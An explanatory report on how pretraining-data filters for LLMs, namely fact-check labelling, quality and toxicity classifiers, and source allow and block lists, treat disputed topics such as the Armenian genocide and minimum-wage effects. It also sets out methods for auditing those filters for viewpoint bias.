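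The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Anyone who uses or rejects the word for the Ottoman killings of Armenians is therefore also making a factual claim about what Ottoman leaders intended. The International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed in 1997 that the killings were genocide, and most historians of the subject agree. A few, such as Guenter Lewy, accept that the massacres happened but doubt that the government planned them centrally.

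Official positions depend on the country and the date. Ottoman courts-martial in 1919 and 1920 convicted several wartime leaders, some in their absence, for their part in the massacres, so Turkey's present position departs from an earlier official finding. In 2019 the US House of Representatives recognised the genocide by 405 votes to 11.

That vote suggests that a panel of American Democrats and Republicans would agree quickly. A panel balanced between supporters of Turkey's government and of its largest opposition party might also agree quickly, but on the opposite answer, because both parties reject the term. Balancing raters along one country's political divide doesn't correct for a belief that both sides share.

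### Minimum wages and employment

David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. They found no loss of jobs from the increase. David Neumark and William Wascher (2000) repeated the comparison with payroll records and found that employment had fallen. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues (2019) studied 138 state minimum-wage increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years.

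Economists as a group were no more united. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed and most of the rest were uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimated in 2021 that a gradual rise to $15 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty.

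The claim "raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is hard to label partly because it leaves out the size of the increase. Almost every economist would expect a minimum of $100 an hour to destroy jobs, and nobody could measure the effect of an extra five cents. A labeller should mark the general claim as open. A stronger claim, such as the café owner's "Every study prooves it", can still be false.

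### Labels that expire

A label records the result of a test on a particular day. When Facebook changed its rule, it could stop deleting posts at once. But if a developer had used the old rule to filter a pretraining corpus in March 2021, the resulting model would have lacked the removed material for as long as people used it. To fix this, the developer would have had to recover the documents and train again, or try to supply the missing material in a later stage of training.

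A label can also become outdated without any change in the evidence. Under the rule "a claim is incorrect if it contradicts the CDC", a labeller in October 2025 would have marked a page as incorrect for suggesting that infant vaccines might cause autism. A month later, the CDC had changed its position, and the rule would have applied instead to a page that flatly denied the link.

Web archives add another problem because they hold old copies of pages. In the December 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the CDC wrote that "no links have been found" between any vaccine ingredients and autism. A corpus built from several years of snapshots may contain two contradictory official texts from the same web address, with nothing in the text to show which came later. An allow list that always admits the CDC's site would admit both.

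Some labels stay accurate much longer than others. New Jersey's minimum wage in 1992 won't change, but a label on a claim about the origin of COVID-19 could have been out of date within weeks. A data team can plan for this by storing each label with its date and the test used to assign it, and by rechecking the labels most likely to change before every new training run.

### How sure a labeller must be

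Even the best evidence leaves some chance of error, so the guideline has to specify how much is tolerable. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone can't settle this. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a manufacturer should be far more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes, and the need to weigh their consequences, inductive risk.

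Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything and can instead report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. That may work for science, but it doesn't help a team whose filter either admits a document or excludes it, because the team has to make that decision itself.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) extends Rudner's point to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one example, different pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, over about twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who tends to call borderline slides cancerous will raise more false alarms about the chemical but miss fewer real dangers. A labeller deciding whether a borderline sentence denies a massacre faces the same trade-off before anyone sets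 a threshold.

The trade-off has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a document's main claim is false, *R* the cost of a wrongful removal and *K* the cost of wrongly keeping a false document. Removal does damage only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*. Keeping the document does damage only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is *pK*. The developer should remove the document when removal is cheaper:

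(1 − *p*)*R* < *pK*

*R* < *p*(*R* + *K*)

*p* > *R*/(*R* + *K*)

If wrongly removing a document does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, then *R* = 4, *K* = 1 and the threshold for removal is 4/5, or 0.8. When the probability *p* that the claim is incorrect is 0.7, the expected harm is 1.2 from removing the document and 0.7 from keeping it, so the developer keeps it. At *p* = 0.9, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so the developer removes it. If the values of *R* and *K* are swapped, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the developer will remove many claims that are probably true. That might be defensible for instructions on drug doses, but it would be much harder to defend for history.

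If we treat the experts' 21% for a research-related accident as a probability, the claim that one occurred is 79% likely to be false. With *R* = 4 and *K* = 1, the threshold is 0.8, so the filter keeps a document making that claim. With *R* = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the filter removes it. Two developers could therefore agree on every fact about the virus and still train on different accounts of its origin because they chose different values of *R*.

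The rule makes two simplifying assumptions: that correct decisions do no harm, and that removing one document doesn't affect how much harm losing another would do. In practice, removing one of ten thousand similar articles does little harm, while removing the only account by a survivor in some language may do a great deal, so *R* should rise as similar documents become scarcer.

The rule also requires the labeller's probabilities to be accurate. Among claims that a labeller rates 80% likely to be false, about 80% should turn out false. A team can check this on questions with known answers, such as capital cities, but not on a live dispute, which has no agreed answer. A labeller whose probabilities are accurate for capital cities may not be as accurate about wars.

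### Documents that quote a falsehood to reject it

A correction usually has to repeat the error it corrects. The fact-check *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) disputes Kennedy's claims about vaccines, autism, COVID-19 and the origins of Lyme disease, so it has to share much of the interview's vocabulary. A classifier that relies on words and short phrases may give both a high misinformation score, because the difference lies in a few words such as "baseless" and in who is speaking.

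Larger models make this mistake too. Kristina Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems that Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models often failed to distinguish statements an author makes from statements the author only mentions, so they flagged text that opposed misinformation or hate speech. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors. Some classifiers also make mistakes because developers give them only the first few hundred words of a text, which may include the myth but not the rebuttal.

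The CDC page can cause the opposite error. It has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", followed by text arguing that the agency should never have made that claim. A program that searches for the correct sentence will find it in the heading.

Wrongful removals of this kind are especially harmful because they take out the documents that explain why a claim is false. The guideline should therefore depend on what the author asserts, not on which sentences appear. With that change, the data team's one-sentence draft might become: "Remove a document only if its author asserts, as the main point, a factual claim that specialists reject and that the evidence makes at least 80% likely to be false on the date of the label."

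Labellers using this version would remove pages asserting that vaccines cause autism and pages denying that the Ottoman massacres of Armenians took place. They would keep pages arguing either side on minimum wages and on a laboratory accident. They would still struggle with an author who accepts that the massacres happened but disputes the intent behind them. If one viewpoint loses more documents than another, the rule also doesn't settle whether that is because more of its documents are false.

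### Models as fact-checkers

No team could pay people to apply such a rule to billions of pages, so models now do much of the labelling. A model has its own biases, which may come from its pretraining data or from post-training. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (October 2026), AlDahoul and Zaki reported on one possible bias, the tendency to treat a claim as more doubtful because of the poster's job.

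The researchers took short claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated and attached them to invented social-media profiles. In the most controlled tests, four versions of a profile differed only in the job, such as line cook, warehouse lead, accountant or logistics executive. The researchers then measured how much probability the model gave to the answer "False". They compared base models with their post-trained versions in six model families to see what post-training had changed.

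Only Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, made models more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs. The effect appeared in two models, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B. It did not appear when Meta post-trained the base model behind Tülu-3 70B, which suggests that the recipe caused it, not the pretraining. The comparison covers five of the six model families because Google's Gemma failed a validity check.

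In OLMo-2, the base model was slightly more inclined to believe a line cook than an executive, while the trained model slightly favored the executive. The effect is below one percentage point. The reversal first appeared in supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns from example conversations. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 of these conversations but did not find the cause. About 2% of the profile pairs received different verdicts, both before and after training. In final verdicts, training mostly removed the base model's leniency.

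A secondary test varied the poster's party on politically neutral claims. Post-training made two models, Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B, relatively more doubtful of posters labelled as Republicans than of posters labelled as Democrats, and shifted OLMo-2 in the opposite direction. The researchers treat these results cautiously, and because the claims were neutral, the test can't show how a model would judge a partisan claim from a partisan source. The results do give a data team a reason to hide the author and web address from a labelling model, though this can also hide the source's record, which can be evidence. All seven commercial models the researchers tested were more suspicious of a poster with two earlier posts rated false.

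None of those seven models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled claims false more often when the poster had lower status. Their accuracy is a bigger problem for filtering. With no profile attached, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68 to 70% of the true claims false. Their overall scores imply that they caught roughly 94% of the false ones.

Suppose a developer used such a model on 1,000 claims, of which 100 were false. It would correctly flag about 94 of the false claims and wrongly flag about 620 of the 900 true ones. A flagged claim would have about a 13% chance of being false, far below the 80% that the rule requires when *R* is four times *K*.

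The test was hard because the models judged brief political claims without searching for evidence, and the researchers had turned their reasoning off or set it low. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, averaging 79% accuracy across true and false claims. Larger models that can look up sources should do better, but cost pushes developers towards small ones, like the grader that Meituan's engineers trained.

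## What quality and toxicity classifiers reward and remove

Developers sort most web text with classifiers much smaller than the models in that fact-checking test. How these classifiers score each side of a dispute depends partly on whether that side's writing happens to resemble their training examples.

### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI set the pattern in 2020 with the filter for GPT-3, an early large language model. Its engineers assembled a reference set from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They trained a classifier to distinguish this set from random pages of Common Crawl. The classifier used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Words more common in the reference set than in the crawl tend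 to get positive weights. A high score therefore means a page's vocabulary is similar to that of an encyclopedia, a book or a popular news story.

The filter had no fixed threshold. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, the program drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. OpenAI set the distribution's parameter to 9, so a page with score *s* had this chance of survival:

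(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

OpenAI wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages, plus a few that were unlike the reference set. A page that scored 1 always survived. The chance of survival was 42% at a score of 0.9, 19% at 0.8, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, applied the same rule with its own classifier. A parameter of 9 would have kept only 6% of documents, and *The Pile* used 3, which kept 24%.

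The random draw can let unusual text through, but the filter can still favor one side of a dispute. If pages on one side typically score 0.9 and pages on the other 0.8, the filter keeps more than twice as large a share of the first side's pages.

### Whose writing scored well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it scored higher. They used an open copy of WebText in which 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and The Guardian at the top. The Reddit users who had picked the original links were mostly male and mostly under 30. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

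The team scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Students everywhere write about sports, films, school events and elections, and the team could use each school's location to match its articles with census and election data. The sample includes only schools that used one website template, so it isn't random. Newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas had higher average scores.

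| Feature of the school's area | Correlation with the newspaper's average score |
|---|---|
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 0.30 |
| Median home value | 0.27 |
| Rural share of the population | −0.30 |
| Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote | −0.33 |

The individual effects were modest. With other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where home values were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the demographic factors in the main analysis together explained 14% of the variation between schools. But the keep rule magnifies small differences. When a page's score drops from 0.90 to 0.89, its chance of being kept falls by about 8%.

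The correlation with Republican votes shows that a filter with no political rule can give lower scores, on average, to writing from places with particular political leanings. It does not show that the filter penalised conservative opinions, because Republican counties tend to be more rural and have fewer graduates, and the main analysis left out vote share. A county's vote is also a poor guide to the politics of one teenage columnist.

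Subject and style had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling of length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted five. The café owner's 41-word post about letting two people go would score lower because it is short and uses these pronouns.

The filter gave no advantage to accurate news. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for 9,900 articles from outlets with a good record on facts and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one (*p* = 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05). A test on that many articles should detect any sizeable difference. The ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and apply to whole outlets, so some articles in the unreliable group may have been accurate.

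The filter's scores were also only weakly related to how people judge writing. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the exam question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tended to prompt personal stories. The filter also gave higher scores to Pulitzer-winning non-fiction than to Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays.

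### From news to question and answer

Many newer quality classifiers use GPT-3's method with different training examples. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) uses fastText, which scores pages from their words and pairs of neighbouring words, and needs little enough compute to run on billions of pages. DCLM keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

Its reference set combines OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, with questions and their highest-voted answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5). It contains no encyclopedia articles or books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains. The negative examples are random web pages. Olmo 3's reference set follows the same idea.

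This change of examples can reverse how a filter treats journalism. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and inspected pages it gave a 0% chance of being high-quality. Many were well-written, informative texts, including news articles. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the news format, and other text that isn't question-and-answer, with low quality. A newspaper report on a disputed election could therefore score well under OpenAI's filter and badly under this one, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

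The new reference set may also favour pages that explain a disagreement to a beginner over pages that argue for one side, because the explanations probably resemble its examples more closely. Reddit users chose the ELI5 answers by voting, and GPT-4 wrote much of OpenHermes.

### The FineWeb-Edu rubric

A developer can also replace the reference set with written criteria. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built at Hugging Face and describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to imitate those scores and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus.

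Penedo and colleagues rounded each page's score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more. About 9% of the corpus, or 1.3 trillion tokens, passed. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), so a one-point difference in the threshold decides whether more than a quarter of the corpus is kept. They chose 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with performance on benchmarks of other skills. With the filter, a trial model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%.

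On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines the share of the right pages it found with the share of its choices that were right. Llama's judgments determined which pages were right, so if Llama misjudges a kind of writing, copying the mistake raises the small model's score.

Other teams have widely reused this standard. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the same educational rubric to German web pages, also with a threshold of 3. *EngGPT2* (2026) included FineWeb-Edu itself in its training data.

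The rubric awards a page up to five points, one at a time. The first is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the second is for addressing education more directly, even if the page is superficial or disorganised. The third requires a coherent text that introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth is for pages like a textbook chapter, with a "clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material without complex content. Penedo and colleagues aimed the rubric at younger pupils because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages. The rubric has no criterion for whether a page is true or fair to those who disagree.

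Nobody has published scores for the following three kinds of text, but the wording suggests how they would fare.

An opinion piece on the minimum wage could pass if it explains the economics and would probably fail if it is mostly about next week's vote. Opponents may have a better chance of passing than supporters, because the rubric marks down material that is too complex for young pupils. In the simplest textbook model of supply and demand, a minimum wage above the market rate reduces employment, so an opponent can make the case with a concept from an introductory lesson. A supporter may need the more advanced idea that an employer with few competitors can hold wages down.

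A memoir by a survivor of the Armenian deportations might earn one or two points, because it would contain names, places and family memories rather than key concepts. A textbook-style summary of the same events could earn four, whether it called them genocide or wartime relocation. The rubric refers to "school curricula" without naming a country, and Turkish and Armenian schools teach very different accounts of 1915.

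A polemic such as the café owner's post might earn one point for touching on economics. If a skilled writer turned it into a calm lesson entitled "Why Minimum Wages Always Destroy Jobs", with definitions and exercises, it could easily pass even though it would still make the false claim.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much such a change of style affects classifier scores. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and in a separate test it rose in all 26 subject areas. Across FineWeb-Edu and two similar classifiers, roughly 5 to 7% of pages failed originally but passed after rewriting.

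In one example, a model rewrote a customer's review of a cup of tea, replacing "I" with "a user" and adding a heading but keeping the topic the same. The review's score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a pass. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors, so the figures are approximate.

Part of the problem is the labels. When master's students scored 100 pages using the same rubric, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers chose pages where rewriting made the biggest difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

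### Distance from the ordinary web

A classifier that learns from a reference set does not simply choose the pages most like it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, a study from Apple, show that a perfect classifier of this kind would give a document the score

*r* / (*r* + *w*)

where *r* is how common such text is in the reference set and *w* is how common it is in the web crawl. Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the crawl, while formal definitions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. The explanations score 0.67 and the definitions 0.91. The filter prefers the definitions, even though explanations are ten times as common in the reference set.

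Nait Saada and colleagues then trained small models on text filtered at different levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on school science questions, but with most reference sets, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. They concluded that "quality" in these classifiers is closer to similarity to the reference set in style or subject than to a general property of good text.

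In a dispute, a view could score lower because it is common. If thousands of business owners post the same complaint in similar words, that complaint becomes typical web text, so its *w* rises and its score falls. Real classifiers may not distinguish opinions this finely, but they can easily distinguish types of writing, such as short angry posts and policy reports.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a developer gains by excluding low-scoring text altogether. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a model judge which of two texts had more educational value and turned the judgments into ratings. A language model trained only on the highest-rated text averaged 40.2% on ten tasks, compared with 45.0% for one trained on randomly selected text. A third model, trained on text sampled so that higher-rated texts were more likely to be chosen, averaged 1.8 points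 more than the model trained on randomly selected text.

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models on text filtered with GPT-3's rule for keeping documents, applied at six levels of strictness. Gururangan and colleagues cite it as showing that aggressive filtering made models worse at later tasks. These results suggest that a developer can admit more kinds of writing without hurting performance, but the best level of strictness depends on the tasks.

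### Subjects that lose space

Quality classifiers also change the mix of subjects in a corpus. Li and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from each of six corpora into 26 subjects. They measured how evenly the documents were spread using entropy, which is highest when every subject is equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common subjects that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

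| Corpus | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.44 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.38 | 20.8 |
| DCLM | 4.31 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 (the Olmo 3 corpus) | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 13.3 |

The three largest subjects make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu but only 26.5% of CuraWeb. Law, business and entertainment have smaller shares in FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues have an interest in this comparison because they built CuraWeb to be broad, and they sorted the documents with their own classifier. But Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own corpus. Their filter favoured education and a group of pages on history, culture and politics, and reduced business, finance and law.

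A filter can therefore keep political subjects while removing the texts in which people argue about them. Li and colleagues' quality filter removed pages from online communities at a much higher rate than average. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia text better than one trained on the unfiltered corpus, but predicted text from the forums Gab and 4chan less well. Counting the subjects in a corpus won't detect this loss, because a corpus can cover every subject and still contain only one side of each dispute.

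A newer filter could remove most current affairs. In the Amazon study *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) rated web pages by how long their information stays useful, from breaking news to "completely evergreen" material such as mathematics, history and how-to guides. Keeping only evergreen pages improved results in mathematics and coding. It also beat a mixture with 10% time-sensitive text, which suggests that broadening a corpus can sometimes worsen results.

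News and editorials make up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text. Varshney and colleagues accept that a detailed analysis of a recent policy change may be educational and well reasoned, but their filter would still remove it. They also tried keeping only culturally "universal" pages, which improved results in mathematics and coding but slightly worsened them on a broad test of knowledge. They attribute the decline to the loss of law, social science and regional history.

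A developer could adopt such a filter just to improve a model's arithmetic. In 2021, the filter would have discarded much of the reporting on the origin of COVID-19 while keeping general explanations of how viruses spread. If one side's evidence had appeared mainly in news reports and the other's in reference articles, the filter would have favoured the second side, even if its evidence was weaker.

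### What toxicity filters remove

Toxicity filters look for insults, hatred or sexual content. Some check pages against a word list, and others are classifiers trained on comments that people labelled abusive. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested five such filters and two quality filters on samples of Common Crawl. They identified people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin in the open database Wikidata, and calculated the share of mentions that each filter removed.

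| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of mainly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Quality filter with a Wikipedia reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% |
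| Quality filter with a WebText reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% |

All five toxicity filters removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, while both quality filters did the opposite. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor, so some of the gap reflects the kind of page the names appeared on rather than a mistake by the filters.

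The toxicity filters also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so replacing one with the other would change most of what a developer removes. Quality filters could not replace either toxicity filter. The quality filter with a Wikipedia reference set kept more than 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged.

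A toxicity classifier learns what counts as offensive partly from the judgments of the people who labelled its training examples. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective's toxicity scores match the attitudes of conservative, white, female labellers, who tend to see African-American dialects as more toxic. GPT-3's quality filter gave lower scores to newspapers from Republican areas. A pipeline that combines quality and toxicity filters may therefore disadvantage different groups at different steps, and checking one filter won't reveal the overall effect.

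Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) compared filters with human judgment in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what a filter flagged and 91.3% of what a guardrail flagged.

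The 88.5% figure doesn't show how much of all filtered text is wrongly removed, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are likely to be harder cases than typical flagged text. The students also judged single sentences, whereas developers often remove whole documents. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because both usually chose to keep the sentence.

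Some of the errors were obvious, though. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. One student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information.

The audit also found that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Hatebase flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people more often, but by a smaller margin. The comparison shows that the choice of word list affects which groups lose text. It can't show how often a filter flags all mentions of a group, because it left out sentences that no filter flagged.

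The filters and guardrails differed sharply on politics. None of the four filters flagged a sentence claiming that Democrats were letting in huge numbers of foreigners to gain voters, but all three guardrails did. One student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. The students cited preserving a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and slanted framing as a reason to remove 17. They were judging harm, not accuracy, so their judgments don't show whether the claim about Democrats was true.

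Because of this difference, a developer who uses a guardrail only to remove abuse from pretraining data could also remove political argument. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that no filter had flagged.

### How to audit a filter

Developers can check how a filter treats a dispute by having people judge the pages it rejects and by testing it on texts written for that purpose. Neither check requires training a language model, so developers can do both before choosing a threshold.

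To audit real pages, the team draws random samples of rejected and accepted pages on one topic and hides the filter's decisions. A politically mixed panel then records which side each page takes and whether it has the fault the filter is supposed to catch. For a dispute between countries, the panel also needs people from those countries. The team should store every member's answer, not just the majority verdict.

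If the panel finds that 30% of the 400 rejected pages lack the fault, the true share of wrongful removals among all rejected pages is probably between about 25% and 35%, provided the panel's judgments are sound. A team that oversamples borderline pages has to correct for that when it calculates the share.

The team should estimate what share of each side's sound pages the filter removed, because the number of wrongful removals can mislead when one side may have published more. To estimate that share, the panel also needs to see pages that passed. Suppose the topic has 10,000 sound pages from supporters of a higher minimum wage and 2,000 from opponents, and the filter removes 1,000 of the supporters' pages and 400 of the opponents'. Supporters lose more pages, but opponents lose a larger share, 20% compared with 10%.

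Such a gap could come from viewpoint, or from differences in length, style or subject. To separate these causes, the team needs matched pairs, each consisting of two texts alike in topic, style and length that differ in viewpoint. One short pair might read:

> The state should raise its minimum wage, because many full-time workers here struggle to pay their rent.

> The state should keep its minimum wage, because many small restaurants here struggle to pay their staff.

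The texts in real pairs should be as long as typical web pages, and their factual claims should be equally well supported. Supporters of each view should check that they would be willing to defend the text on their side. Otherwise the team may be comparing a good argument with a caricature.

Suppose the team runs 500 such pairs through the filter at its normal threshold, with these results:

| | Filter keeps side B | Filter removes side B |
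|---|---|---|
| **Filter keeps side A** | 300 pairs | 30 pairs |
| **Filter removes side A** | 60 pairs | 110 pairs |

The filter removes 170 of side A's texts and 140 of side B's, or 34% against 28%. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the team can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 410 pairs in which both texts met the same fate, since they favour neither side. If the filter were even-handed, the other 90 pairs would behave like coin tosses and split roughly 45 to 45. The test measures how far the actual split of 60 to 30 departs from that:

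(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

An even-handed filter would produce a result at least this lopsided only about twice in a thousand tests (*p* ≈ 0.002), which is good evidence that the filter treats the two sides differently. The estimated gap is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to ten. Across a million texts from each side, that gap would mean 60,000 more removals from side A.

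A result that isn't significant would be weaker evidence of fairness. With 90 pairs treated differently, a split of 54 to 36 would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard, even though it could reflect a real bias. A team that audits 20 topics should also expect about one significant result by chance, even if the filter is perfectly even-handed, so it should repeat the test with new pairs before changing anything.

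The team can also rewrite both texts in each pair, once as an encyclopedia entry and once as an angry post, much as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with ordinary pages. If the gap between the sides appears only in the angry versions, the classifier may be reacting to particular insults or slogans. If it appears in both versions, the classifier has probably learned to associate one side's viewpoint itself with low quality, and the team should look for the same association in the reference set or the labels.

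A filter can pass the matched-pair test and still remove far more of one side's real pages, because the test pairs are matched on length and style. The team can then use the panel's notes on the rejected pages to check whether those pages had faults or were only short, personal or informal.

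## Choosing which sources to admit or block

Allow lists and block lists filter pages by domain, the part of the web address that identifies the site, such as bbc.co.uk. They treat every page on a site the same way, so blocking a newspaper for false political stories would also remove its court reports and football results.

Developers often borrow their lists of sources to admit or block from people who had other purposes. Reddit users were sharing links, Wikipedia's editors were choosing citations, rating firms were advising readers and advertisers, and governments were restricting foreign broadcasters.

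### Reddit votes and Wikipedia's list of sources

OpenAI originally built WebText, the Reddit-based collection in GPT-3's reference set, to train its 2019 language model GPT-2. It used Reddit votes as an allow list, which few developers do now. About 45 million links had enough upvotes, and roughly eight million documents remained after cleaning. Votes measure interest more than accuracy. Samuel Gehman and colleagues found in 2020 that users of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned, had shared at least 40,000 of the documents.

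Developers can use Wikipedia both as text and for its editors' ratings of other sites. The editors kept having the same arguments about the same outlets, so they now record the outcomes on a public page of "perennial sources". Any editor can join a discussion, and an experienced one closes it by weighing the arguments, not just counting votes. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally not cite a deprecated outlet at all. They deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017.

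Some ratings depend on the subject. By 2023 the editors considered Fox News generally reliable on most topics but not on politics or science. In 2024 they rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict while still accepting much of its other work. A filter that checks only the domain can't apply such ratings, so the developer would have to add a topic classifier or else keep or block the whole site.

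The editors are also answering a narrower question than a developer's, because they only decide whether an encyclopedia can cite an outlet to support a fact. A model has to learn facts too, but it also has to learn what people believe and how they argue, and a widely read newspaper is good evidence of that even if it has a poor record on accuracy.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so editors' ratings of outlets partly determine what a neutral article contains. If editors misjudge a group of outlets, the articles will reflect the mistake, and a developer who checks a corpus against Wikipedia won't detect it. Poor sources also get past the editors. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found Wikipedia articles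 and X Community Notes that cited sites in a large pro-Kremlin network.

### What the rating firms measure

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists in an appendix. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 each for correcting errors and separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other 25 points are for openness about owners, advertising, managers and authors. NewsGuard considers a site that scores below 60 generally unreliable.

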